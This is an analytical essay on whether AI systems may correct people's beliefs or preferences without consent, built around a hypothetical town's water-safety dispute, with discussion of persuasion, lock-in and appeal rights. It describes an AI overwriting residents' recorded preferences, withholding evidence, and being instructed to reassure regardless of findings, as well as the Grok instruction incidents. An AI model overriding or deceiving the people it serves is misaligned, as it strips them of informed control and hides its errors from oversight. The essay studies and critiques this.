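Ahlstrom-Vij defends epistemic paternalism when it meets two further conditions, which Croce sets out in *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*. The burden-of-proof condition requires evidence that everyone affected is highly likely to benefit, compared with the relevant alternatives. The alignment condition requires that other considerations, such as people's health or money, support the interference or at least don't count against it. Ahlstrom-Vij considers only whether each one counts for or against the interference, because it is often hard to weigh knowledge against something as different as comfort or money.

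An AI can nearly always ask before correcting someone. Costello and colleagues' conversations still worked when participants were warned beforehand, so it would be hard to argue that correction has to be a surprise. The comparison isn't perfect, because those participants had agreed to take part in a study. Frightened residents might refuse to have the conversation, and the AI would then have to decide whether it could still try to correct them.

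Goldman adds that we must have reason to think the person who interferes is an expert. Croce disagrees, and gives examples of what experts fail to notice. In one, a student is working on a famous mathematical problem that others have already solved. His supervisor, a leading mathematician, has advised him to work through it from the beginning so that he understands it. A week later she forgets her advice, stops at his desk and tells him the solution. She is an expert, means to help and tells him the truth, but she has spoiled his chance to understand the problem for himself.

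In another of Croce's examples, Emma and Frank have to choose 40 candidates from 200 CVs. Emma has noticed that Frank is biased against women, so she gives him the CVs without names and tells him only afterwards whose they were. She is justified because she has noticed his bias and found a good way around it, and she doesn't need to be better at recruitment than he is. But Croce thinks she would no longer be justified if she knew that Frank was suspicious of his colleagues and would stop trusting her when he found out.

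He concludes that expertise is neither sufficient nor necessary. The person interfering has to be better placed than the other person on the matter in question, even if only because they are free of a particular bias. They must also reach their decision through sound judgement, not luck, and be sensitive to what the other person needs.

The mathematician is a convincing example of why expertise isn't enough. Emma's case is less conclusive, because Frank's problem is a bias in his own judgement, which a colleague can see without special training. But someone would have to know toxicology, or rely on someone who does, to tell that the residents of Happyville are wrong about cancer. An AI that interfered there would need to meet both Goldman's requirement and Croce's. It might know exactly what the assessors found and still not realise that one resident, a retired chemist, wants to read their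 report herself before hearing anyone's conclusion.

### A murder with a missing clue

In 2025, the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi gave a reason to be wary of epistemic paternalism even if people have no special right to run their own inquiries. A piece of evidence can bear on more than one question, and what it shows depends on what else a person knows. Hiding evidence from someone to protect one of their beliefs may therefore damage another.

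His example uses characters from a murder mystery. Wadsworth has killed Green, and Mustard knows it. Wadsworth's fingerprints were on the weapon, he had no alibi, and Green was about to report him for insurance fraud. Mustard wants to convince Peacock, but a witness saw Green's former wife, Scarlett, leaving the house that evening. Peacock reads too much into the couple's bitter divorce, so the sighting might lead her to blame Scarlett. Mustard leaves the sighting out, and Peacock correctly concludes that Wadsworth did it.

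Mustard doesn't know that Peacock is aware of two other facts about Scarlett: she works for a big insurance company, and she has gambling debts that she must pay soon. If Peacock had also known about the sighting, she would have realised that Scarlett was involved in the fraud. Mustard has prevented that true belief while securing a different one. Joshi calls this an epistemic spillover, by analogy with a factory whose pollution harms people who never bought its products.

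The same could happen in Happyville. Suppose the assessors' report lists everything dissolved in the water, all at levels safe for most people. The AI leaves out the list because unfamiliar chemical names frighten people. One resident's doctor has told her to avoid salt, and the list would have shown her that the water is high in sodium. She now correctly believes the water won't give her cancer, but she drinks more of it than she should.

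One could reply that spillovers may also be good, since the missing list might save someone else from a different mistake. Joshi answers that people generally judge evidence well, though they go wrong on some questions. If so, withholding evidence will usually do harm on the questions where they would have used it well. He also thinks that people who cause a harmful spillover are responsible for it, even if they do good elsewhere. For example, painting a beautiful mural doesn't excuse polluting a lake with the leftover paint.

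Joshi doesn't reject every case of correcting people without their consent. A mathematics teacher can hold back an answer with little risk, because the effects stay within a subject she knows. A criminal trial is about one question that matters far more than any false impression the jurors form, and they can look up whatever they like after the trial. Public policy is different because it draws on many fields, and keeping a whole population from misleading evidence would take constant effort.

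### Could an AI know enough?

By Joshi's standard, you can safely withhold evidence from a person only if you know what other subjects it bears on and what other evidence they already have. Human experts struggle with both. A toxicologist who tried to foresee every consequence of leaving out the list would have to judge questions about heart disease and diet, which she may do no better than a layperson.

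An AI has an advantage here because it can draw on toxicology, medicine and nutrition together, and might recognise at once that the list matters to people who have to avoid salt. It may also have years of a resident's messages, perhaps including one about her diet. Joshi cites research showing that people often misjudge what their political opponents believe, and that those most active in trying to persuade others misjudge it more. An AI with a long record of someone's own words might well judge that person's beliefs more accurately.

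Even so, such a record contains what she typed, which is only part of what she knows. Her doctor's advice may have come in a conversation that morning. She may have read an article the AI showed her and forgotten it, or saved it because she thought it was ridiculous. Nguyen and Salim found that models confuse what a user believes with what is true, so an AI may misread even the evidence it has. Collecting enough records to avoid these mistakes would mean watching her far more closely than most people would accept from someone who only wanted to correct their beliefs.

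Her interests can change too. Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, imagines a library visitor who wants to learn about the Vietnam War. A well-read stranger hides an unreliable book so that she won't choose it. But she may become more interested in war photography or in the battles her father fought in, and the unreliable book might have been a good place to start on those. The stranger could have found this out by asking her. Simpson points out that anyone who consults people as they go is helping them rather than interfering. Similarly, as an AI asks a person questions to fill the gaps in its records, it learns more about what would help her and acts less without her consent.

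Personal records don't help when a developer makes one rule for everybody. Suppose an instruction to leave out the list spares 300 of Happyville's residents a needless fright but hides the sodium content from 20 who need to avoid sodium. The instruction doesn't meet the burden-of-proof condition, which requires that everyone is highly likely to benefit, even though it may seem beneficial on average.

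Joshi recommends an approach discussed by the philosopher Endre Begby, in which an expert mentions the troublesome evidence and explains that researchers have already taken it into account. The AI could tell residents that they may come across an alarming old study of the substance, and that the assessors read it and found its samples were contaminated. A resident who knows something unusual can then still use the study. The approach works only if she trusts the assessors, and a dishonest speaker can use it to make people dismiss good evidence before they have seen it. But she can still check the study, which she couldn't do if she had never heard of it.

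### Better beliefs or a better life?

Bullock asks in *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good* why improving someone's beliefs should justify interfering with that person. One answer is that true beliefs help people live better. If so, she argues, epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism, and a paternalist who cares about people's lives will sometimes have reason to make their beliefs worse. Placebos can relieve pain, but she says they depend on deceiving the patient. An inflated opinion of oneself may protect against depression. American officials have exaggerated the dangers of drugs, and if the exaggeration had made people's lives better, such a paternalist couldn't object to it merely because it was false.

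In Happyville, the equivalent of a placebo is a filter that does nothing. Suppose it costs 5 per household and reassures people as well as the real one. The costs per household, using the experts' 1%, are then:

- bottled water: 150
- a real filter: 100
- a dummy filter: 5, plus an expected loss from illness of 10, making 15

A Director who cared only about residents' welfare would install the dummy if sure that the experts were right and that nobody would find out. But if the AI's estimate of 12% were correct, the expected loss would be 120 and the dummy would cost 125, more than the real filter. The residents would also have stopped buying the bottled water that was protecting them. Deception therefore increases the loss when the experts are wrong, because it removes the precautions people would have taken.

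This objection applies to preference correction, in which true beliefs matter because they help people achieve their aims. Preference correction can rule out the dummy filter only by adding a separate commitment to honesty, like the one Kazeev and Phan treat as a limit on what an AI may do.

The other answer Bullock considers is that knowledge is valuable in itself, whether or not it makes anyone's life better. But then its value has to be weighed against people's claim to run their own lives. If a competent adult doesn't want to know her medical results, that is a reason not to tell her. Every interference overrides a claim of this kind, so the alignment condition would never allow interference.

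*Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good* (Croce, 2020) describes a case in which this seems too strict. A man donates bone marrow to a friend and asks his doctor not to tell him about any side effects. The operation goes well, and the doctor tells him so anyway because she knows he is a hypochondriac and will worry otherwise. His request was a reason to stay silent, but it seems a weak one compared with his relief. If she was right to tell him, we have to weigh such reasons against each other, which Ahlstrom-Vij wanted to avoid, and an AI would have to do so for people it doesn't know.

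Bullock sets aside people who can't make competent decisions about their own inquiry, such as young children. Croce replies that the line is hard to draw, because someone who doesn't know he is biased may be no more able to decide how to correct the bias than a child is to plan her own education. He has a point about bias, but an AI should be very reluctant to extend it to everyone with a false belief. If a false belief were enough to make someone incompetent, nobody whose preferences an AI set out to correct would have a say in the correction. If the assessors are right, the residents of Happyville are mistaken about one substance, but they otherwise seem capable of deciding what to read.

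### The people with the power to interfere

Goldman himself warned that "there are historical reasons for being very cautious about state control of information." Aird (2022) develops this worry in *A puzzle of epistemic paternalism*, using false claims about Covid-19 as his example. He argues that removing such claims from public view can work. In one study he cites, the sharing of fake news articles on Facebook fell by 75% after the company banned advertising by fake news sites. But only governments and large companies can do this on a wide scale, and they should not be trusted to do it. Social media companies earn money by keeping people on their sites, which false stories often help them do. Governments have hidden massacres and manipulated the evidence for wars.

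Aird also imagines a government that gains the power to censor during a pandemic and uses it well. The government later becomes corrupt and uses the same power to silence journalists who report on it. He adds that the problem may be unavoidable, because conspiracy theories spread most where institutions are untrustworthy. Institutions that could be trusted to censor falsehoods would therefore have less need to do so.

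Aird's conclusion that nobody can adopt such policies is too strong. The judge in Goldman's example also works for the state, and most people accept the rules of evidence. The rules are public and cover one trial, lawyers for both sides know what the jury hasn't heard, and a higher court can overturn the decision. Aird's argument does show that the case for interference depends on checks like these, as well as on how good the interferer's information is. Estlund's question about what makes an expert the boss applies just as much to a company.

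The developer of a widely used AI has the kind of power Aird describes, with fewer natural checks. People usually notice when a social media company deletes their posts, and they can complain. But when an AI leaves a study out of an answer, the reader doesn't know that anything is missing, and the study's author never hears of the conversation. A developer could also make the same omission in every conversation about the subject at once. Even a well-meaning developer would need to give outsiders some way to find out what it had told the AI to leave out.

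### What is an argument worth if the AI can argue for anything?

The best argument for correcting people in conversation has been that giving them reasons leaves them free to judge for themselves. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues complicated this argument in 2026 when they found that AI can talk people into conspiracy theories. People can respond to an AI's reasons, and feel that they have thought the matter through, while moving further from the truth.

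*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, and argues that it may not be reliably truthful. In that case, finding an argument convincing would no longer be much of a reason to believe its conclusion. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. For example, someone who learns that a red lamp is shining on a wall that looks red loses her reason for thinking the wall is red, even though she hasn't learned that it is another color.

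The more persuasive an AI is, the less a resident learns from being convinced by it. Suppose an AI can make a convincing case for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If she thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, hearing a convincing case for it should make her 75% sure, just as an expert's endorsement would at the same rates. If a more persuasive AI can make a convincing case for 99% of true claims and 90% of false ones, hearing one should make her only about 52% sure. If she still trusts the feeling of being convinced as much as she did before, she will be 75% sure of claims that are only about 52% likely to be true.

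A resident who dismisses a brilliant argument from a machine may therefore be reasoning well. The paper also warns that persuasive AI could encourage motivated reasoning, in which people look for support for what they already want to believe. A resident who wanted to keep fearing the water could ask an AI for the best case against the water and get a persuasive one.

Requiring the AI to say only true things should help. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, persuasion depended largely on evidence, and there is usually less true evidence for a false claim than for a true one. But true statements can still mislead. Everything Mustard told Peacock was true, but what he omitted kept her from discovering the fraud. An AI instructed to win an argument could select facts in the same way. This would be closer to what Goldman's judge does than to an open discussion, except that the listener would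 not know there were rules about what she could hear.

Whether giving someone reasons respects them therefore depends on how the speaker chose those reasons. An AI that reported what it found in the evidence would have told Happyville's residents that the water was dangerous if the assessors had found that it was. An AI instructed to calm the town would have told them it was safe whatever the assessors found. Since the assessors found no danger, both AIs would give a resident the same facts, perhaps in the same words, and she couldn't tell from the conversation which one she was talking to.

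## How could the AI's errors or its developer's views become entrenched?

Suppose the ten assessors were wrong and Happyville's water was making people ill. An AI instructed to calm the town would keep telling residents that the water was safe, and so would an honest AI that had misread the evidence. Residents' complaints would normally reveal either error. But an AI that corrects preferences is likely to treat those complaints as mistakes, because they depend on a belief it rejects. A mistaken or partial judgment can then become entrenched, meaning that it becomes harder to detect and reverse because people or systems have already acted on it.

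### How dissent drops out of the record

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, the water causes illness, but the AI that advises the town puts the risk at 1%. Three hundred residents rightly think the water is dangerous and want a filter, while the other 700 don't. The AI can tell that 150 of the 300 want a filter only because of this belief, which it considers false, so it records them as not wanting one. The developer then trains the next model on the town's records. The new model learns that few people want filters, and it changes half of the remaining records of people who do. After n rounds, the share of the town on record as wanting a filter is 30% × (½)ⁿ.

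| | Recorded as wanting a filter | Share of the town | Record agrees with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 300 | 30% | 70% |
| After one round | 150 | 15% | 85% |
| After two rounds | 75 | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| After three rounds | about 38 | 3.8% | about 96% |

A developer that tested the AI by comparing its views with recorded preferences would see the AI's score rise from 70% to 96%, even though it had learned nothing about the water. If the town had a rule to retest the water whenever more than 10% of residents wanted a filter, the rule would stop applying after the second round.

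All 300 residents still think the water is dangerous, and an official who went from door to door would learn this. If the AI had also persuaded them that the water was safe, the official would find no one who disagreed. A resident who has given up a true belief after talking to the AI will sincerely say in any later survey that she doesn't want a filter. When the AI corrects her in conversation, she can answer back, but that protects the town only while she still disagrees.

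Events may also produce new dissent. If 50 more residents began to suspect the water before each round, the recorded share would fall to 17.5% and then 11.3%, and would eventually settle at 5% instead of disappearing. A contaminant that made people sick overnight would keep producing such doubts, but one that caused cancer after 20 years would produce very few.

The AI in this town has made an honest mistake, but someone could do the same thing deliberately. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) discuss whether developers should adjust people's feedback for quirks of judgment that may hide their "true" values. They ask whether the ability to make such corrections could be "abused to intentionally remove inconvenient feedback". If a water company ran the town's AI, it could remove the complaints this way,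 and the record would look the same as after an honest mistake.

People who expect the AI to discount their views may exaggerate them. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which a system averages three people's ratings of an answer. One person thinks it deserves a 3 and expects each of the others to give it a 6. By giving it a 0, she pulls the average down from 5 to 4. Similarly, a resident who thinks the risk of illness is 20% might say it is 90% if she expects the AI to overwrite her preference. The AI would then have a better reason to call her mistaken.

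Rare views may fade even if no AI overwrites them. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) summarises research in which models trained repeatedly on other models' output covered less of the unusual material in the original data. *LLM Biases* (2026) similarly concludes that a recommendation system retrained on AI agents' choices reproduces and amplifies the agents' patterns, and that the variety of its recommendations depends on how much of the data comes from people choosing for themselves. A true belief found in only 4% of a town's records could easily disappear this way.

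### When people stop checking

Residents could still catch the error if they judged the water for themselves. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, describe how they might stop doing so. Belief offloading means leaving it to an outside source, here an AI, to form, maintain or revise one's beliefs. It has three conditions:

- **Uptake:** the person adopts the belief partly because of what the AI told them.
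- **Formation:** they reason from the belief or act on it.
- **Integration:** the belief lasts and continues to guide them in other situations.

In one of their examples, a newcomer to Cambridge asks an AI where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. She keeps shopping there and gradually comes to see herself as a Waitrose shopper, although her own values might have led her to a cheaper shop. Similarly, a resident who asked about her water could hear that it is safe, stop boiling it, and a year later tell a neighbour that the old worries were silly.

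Guingrich and colleagues offer a definition and a theory but do not measure how often this happens. People have always taken beliefs from teachers and newspapers, but a few AI models now talk to a very large number of people, so an update to one of them can move many beliefs in the same direction. Guingrich and colleagues argue that an AI also differs because it puts together a claim the person would not have reached alone, instead of passing on what someone else believes. This difference is less clear, because textbook writers do something similar.

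In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues that reliable answers can weaken people's understanding, because people who can count on a correct answer have less reason to learn why it is correct. If an AI is wrong about one claim in 100, a resident who checks 20 of its claims has an 82% chance of finding no mistakes. She might sensibly conclude that checking is a waste of time, and then miss an error that affects her health.

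*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap" in which a personal assistant that closely matches its user's preferences earns trust, so the user relies on it more. Its growing influence then ties the user to preferences it learned in the past. To stay in control, people must be able to override the assistant and notice when they need to. A settings page that lets a resident reject a correction is of little use if she no longer suspects that the correction is wrong.

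### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that the exchange of beliefs between people and language models will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that evidence can hardly shift. In the paper's mathematical model, an AI and its users repeatedly take imperfect measurements of the same unknown quantity, such as the level of a contaminant. The users tell the AI their estimates, and the AI combines these with its own and reports the result. The users treat this report as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what they told the AI. They therefore count their own estimates twice, and the AI then learns from their inflated confidence.

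Whether this leads the group astray depends on how much they trust each other. The group locks in a false estimate if

number of users × the AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

Trust of 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence in full, and trust of 0.1 means dividing it by ten. The product is the factor by which confidence is multiplied when it passes from the AI through all its users and back. If it is below 1, the returned confidence shrinks with each trip, and the measurements eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the returned confidence grows exponentially while the evidence from new measurements grows only at a steady rate, so chance errors in the early rounds become permanent. At 1.1, the returned confidence grows more than a hundredfold over 50 trips.

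With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough for lock-in. A chatbot with millions of users would not necessarily cause it, though, because Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give less weight to opinions from larger groups. A poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends.

In this model, nobody overwrites anyone's preferences, and the AI has no agenda. But the users never talk to one another or learn that the AI's report contains their own views, so keeping track of where a claim came from should help. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) simulates a loop in which people relay an AI's reports and the AI then treats what they relay as evidence. The more the simulated people trust a report, the more often they relay it. One method reduced the average number of relays from 5.4 to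 4.5 with one language model and from 5.0 to 4.3 with another. These improvements are modest, and the simulation ran for only three rounds.

Qiu and colleagues also used the language model GPT-4.1 Nano to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an "authority". The same model played the authority, which knew only what the people believed. On all four topics, opinions ended up close to one extreme. For example, the simulated people were evenly balanced at first on whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring, but ended at about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real people would probably converge less easily, because the simulated people had no new evidence to consider and were all copies of one model. The topics were also largely matters of opinion, so the simulations are better evidence that opinions converge than that they converge on errors.

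They looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages about morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could study. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

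Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Something else may have changed at about the same time as the updates. The messages also show what people chose to discuss with a chatbot, which may differ from what they believe. And people's beliefs can become less varied because they have learned the truth. For example, answers to Gapminder's questions about the world would vary less if everyone got them right.

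They also suggest that AI could narrow scientific opinion if authors and reviewers both relied on language models, though they say this claim needs much stronger evidence. If all ten assessors had simply followed the same model's summary of the literature, an AI that adopted their consensus might repeat another AI's mistake.

### How a developer's views get in

A developer chooses what a model learns from, whose ratings shape its answers and what instructions it follows. These choices can favour some beliefs over others, even if nobody at the company means them to.

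Post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, can introduce a bias that probably nobody wanted. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) tested six families of models before and after post-training. They asked the models to judge claims that PolitiFact had already rated, and varied the stated job of the person posting each claim. Post-training with Tülu-3, an openly published recipe, made models slightly more likely to doubt a claim from a service or manual worker, such as a line cook, than the same claim from a professional. Meta's own post-training of the same raw model did not have this effect.

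The effect was smaller than one percentage point, and none of the seven commercial models tested doubted lower-status people more. In OLMo-2 32B, the model studied most closely, giving a person a lower-status job made the model slightly more likely to answer "true" before post-training and slightly more likely to answer "false" afterwards. The final verdicts favoured each group about equally often, so training had mainly removed an earlier leniency towards lower-status people. Still, post-training had changed whom the model believed, and a user would not have noticed the change from a single answer.

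Some developers publish rules on how their models should handle facts. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as its formal framework for model behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which covers an earlier version, the company's own instructions come first, followed by those of developers who build on its models and then those of users. Developers and users can override most of the guidelines. One rule that users can change, listed in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, is "Assume an objective point of view". The 2025 text told the model to rely on evidence for factual matters and, on questions with several perspectives, to describe the significant ones fairly, particularly those supported by reliable sources.

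Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also says Claude should be balanced on contested questions and speak plainly where the evidence is clear. But it says Claude's confidence should match the evidence even if this conflicts with the position of official scientific or government bodies. In Happyville, OpenAI's wording seems to favour the assessors' 1%, while Anthropic's would let a model keep its own estimate of 12% if it had good grounds. Under either set of rules, somebody has to decide which sources are reliable and when the evidence is clear, and the developer does much of this through training.

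Users can't easily contest hidden instructions. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction for it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had altered Grok's instructions without authorisation, and the company began publishing them.

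In July 2025, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions about disputes such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. xAI said the model had looked for Musk's and the company's views so it could match them, and it changed the instructions to prevent this. The February instruction had changed which sources counted, so an AI that followed it while correcting people's preferences would have changed its standard for what is true without telling anyone. The July behaviour seems to have arisen without an instruction to consult Musk, so people could not have found it just by reading the instructions.

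Even a published instruction can have effects that its wording doesn't reveal. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) examined the "Explain this post" feature on X, which uses Grok to add context to posts. They ran the published instructions on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion and collected 1,170 statements of context. About 35% of the statements on pro-choice posts supported the post's position, while a majority of those on pro-life posts did.

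The researchers then removed each of the four guidelines in turn. One told Grok to "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", where "based" is slang for speaking one's mind regardless of who objects. Without this guideline, the tilt was no longer statistically significant. Grok may have favoured one side without saying anything false. The test covered only one subject and one version of Grok, but it shows how an instruction to be truthful can also include an assumption about who is usually wrong.

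A tilt can grow as people influence each other. Tsirtsis and colleagues also had nine models improve posts on contested topics, with instructions to keep the writer's meaning, and found that the models still pushed opinions in particular directions. In their model of a social network, people form opinions partly from posts that an AI has edited. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, then

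long-run shift = one-off shift × (1 − s) / [s + (1 − s)(1 − m)]

Here s is the weight people keep on their original opinion, and m is how much of a writer's opinion survives the editing. If s is 0.3 and m is 0.8, the multiplier is 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.6. Edits that would shift average opinion by 5 points if people didn't influence each other would therefore shift it by about 8 in the long run. In simulations on real networks, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift. If the AI then used public agreement to judge which beliefs are true, it would be relying on opinions that an AI had helped to form.

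### Does training for truth create a political lean?

A developer that wanted to keep its own politics out of a model might try training it only on facts. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether this would work. They trained reward models, which score answers so that training can favour high-scoring ones, to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four sets of facts and three model sizes. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of fact set and model size, the models scored left-leaning statements higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left.

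Political content in the facts doesn't seem to explain the lean. Fulay and colleagues found such content in only about 2% of one set and less than 1% of the others, and the lean remained after they removed it. The models could also have learned a superficial pattern, for example if false statements and right-leaning ones both used the word "not" more often. A simple program that looked only at short sequences of words reproduced the lean for one set of facts, which AI models had generated, but not for the other three.

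The left-leaning statement in a pair may also have been closer to the facts more often. That is plausible for climate change, but the truth-trained models leaned left most strongly on labour unions, and they leaned right on taxes and the death penalty. The models may also have picked up political associations from their earlier training text. Another language model wrote the political statements, which could have introduced further bias. Fulay and colleagues do not determine the cause, and the models they trained were small even for the time.

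More recent tests of complete chatbots also mostly find a left lean. *PoliticsBench* (2026) found a left lean in seven of eight models. Grok's average was slightly to the right of centre, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes the evidence on Grok as mixed, since some evaluations place it on the left with most other models. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of six chatbots before Sweden's 2026 election, Grok's answers were equally close to the Social Democrats and the right-wing Moderates. The study notes that models which all lean towards the Democrats in the United States can look different from one another when compared with another country's parties.

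In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate AI models' answers on 20 divisive issues. The default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama won more approval on average from the liberal side, while Grok's did not. When a model gave each side a short paragraph, the two sides' average approval differed by less than five percentage points. But they deliberately chose questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing, so their results don't show which side's factual beliefs a model would correct more often.

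Even that count wouldn't show whether a model was biased. If the model corrected one party's supporters twice as often as the other's, it might be treating them unfairly, or they might hold twice as many false beliefs on the subjects it covered. An evaluator would need a factual standard to tell which, so a test of political balance can't replace that standard.

Governments can also influence the choice. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order calls for historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, objectivity and acknowledgement of uncertainty, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply these principles in their contracts. Stray and colleagues report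 that AI companies have responded to the order by tuning their models using various tests of neutrality.

Few people would object to the order's description of truth-seeking, but officials have to judge whether a model meets it. The order applies only to federal purchases, but a company may prefer to sell everyone the same model. An administration that disputed a scientific finding could then influence what an AI tells people outside the government.

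### Are written rules easier to correct than human bias?

Human advisers also make mistakes and have political views, and nobody can read their instructions or rerun their decisions. A defender of AI correction could argue that a stable, published rule is easier to fix. Suppose 1,000 people each have their own adviser, and each adviser has an independent 10% chance of being wrong about the water. On average, 100 people get bad advice. If they all use one AI with a 5% chance of being wrong, the average falls to 50, because there is a 95% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 5% chance that all 1,000 do.

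The defender is probably right that the AI is easier to correct than human advisers once somebody has noticed the error. Its developer can correct the advice to all 1,000 people with a single update, whereas someone would have to persuade the 100 mistaken human advisers one by one. But people are less likely to discover the AI's mistake, because everyone has the same wrong answer. With human advisers, 900 people have the right answer and might argue with their neighbours.

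The research on X's feature supports the defender's case, because researchers could trace where an AI's behavior came from, which nobody can do with a human fact-checker's education. X had published the instructions, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace the tilt to one guideline, remove it and measure the difference. AlDahoul and Zaki could find the stage of training that changed how the model they studied interpreted people's jobs, because its developers had released versions from several stages.

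Published rules are less helpful when a model doesn't follow them. The nine models that tilted people's posts did so despite explicit instructions to keep the writer's meaning. Users noticed the change to Grok's instructions in May 2025 because its answers went off topic. If someone had told it to play down reports of illness whenever a user asked about tap water, the answers would have stayed on topic and might have seemed normal. Tsirtsis and colleagues say it is unclear whether the European Union's AI Act requires developers to test for the kind of tilt they found, or to disclose it.

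## How can people find out about a correction and challenge it?

Users caught the changes to Grok's instructions because they could read its answers. A Happyville resident has no such output to check when an AI corrects her preference in the count. If she asks for a filter and the town doesn't buy one, she can't tell whether her neighbours outvoted her or the AI recorded her as not wanting one. Before she can challenge the correction, somebody has to tell her about it in enough detail for her to see where it might be wrong.

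### What should a correction record contain?

People would learn almost nothing from a message that "an AI adjusted your survey response." They know their own beliefs and wishes better than anyone, but they can spot a mistake about those only if they know what the AI assumed.

Suppose all 1,000 residents ask for the filter and the AI uses the expert standard. It corrects 940 of them. It does not correct the other 60 because they have said they would want the filter even at a 1% risk. Rosa is one of the 940, and her record, with invented details, might look like this.

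| Entry | Rosa's record |
|---|---|
| Stated preference | Wants a filter at 100 per household |
| Belief judged false | Unfiltered water gives her household a 20% chance of illness |
| Source for that belief | Her answer to the town's survey |
| Factual standard | Expert consensus, under version 2 of the town's published rules |
| Figure used instead | 1% |
| Evidence | Reports by all ten assessors, who found no sign that the substance causes cancer but can't prove it harmless |
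| Assumption about her values | Illness would cost her household 1,000 |
| Corrected preference | Doesn't want the filter, which would prevent an expected loss of only 10 |
| What would reverse the correction | A chance of illness above 10%, or a cost of illness above 10,000 |
| Effect on the decision | As stated: 1,000 for the filter, none against. After all corrections: 60 for, 940 against. Undoing Rosa's correction alone would not change the result |
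| Expiry | After one year, or sooner if anyone publishes a new test |
| How to challenge it | Write to the town's review panel within 60 days |

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems that supply knowledge should give, on request, an audit trail of their evidence and the conditions under which a conclusion would no longer hold. The entry on what would reverse the correction follows this proposal. If Rosa dreads cancer so much that she would put the cost of illness at 20,000, she can see from it at once that the AI has misjudged her.

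Marchal and colleagues also caution that the reasoning current models write out can be a plausible story about an answer they had already reached. The town should therefore fill in the record from the figures used in the calculation, rather than ask the AI to explain its answer afterwards. A reviewer who repeats the calculation with those figures should get the same result.

The entry on the effect needs the vote totals with and without all the corrections. If Rosa's record covered only her own correction, it would show that the correction made no difference to the result, and the same would be true for each of the other 939 residents. But together, the corrections turned a unanimous vote for the filter into a large majority against it. At least 441 residents would have to get their corrections undone to restore a majority for the filter, so the town needs a way for people to challenge corrections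 as a group.

Correction in conversation requires less paperwork, since Rosa knows that the AI is disagreeing with her. But she doesn't know whether someone told it to persuade her or to leave anything out. Kazeev and Phan suggest that when a law requires an AI to omit something, the AI should flag each affected answer. If the law forbids even that, the developer should publish a general description of what the AI leaves out. Developers could do the same for omissions they choose themselves.

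### What does a challenge need in order to work?

Lawyers have mostly treated this as a matter of due process, the principle that a government must treat people fairly before it takes something from them. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) note that American proposals for regulating AI concentrated on checking whole systems. They argue that individuals should also have a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process and extended to some decisions by private companies.

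Due process usually involves notice, reasons, a hearing, a reviewer who did not make the first decision, and a remedy. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes five ways a challenge can fail, which match these elements fairly closely.

| Element | What it would mean for Rosa | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The town tells her about the correction | She doesn't know there is anything to challenge |
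| Reasons and evidence | She gets the figures and the assessors' reports, and can test them | She knows the AI used 1% but can't check it |
| A hearing | A panel considers her reply | She has evidence but nowhere to take it |
| A different reviewer | Neither the AI nor its developer decides, and the panel follows published criteria | The reviewer can reject her challenge for any reason |
| A remedy | The town restores her preference and, if enough others win, votes again | The panel agrees with her and nothing changes |

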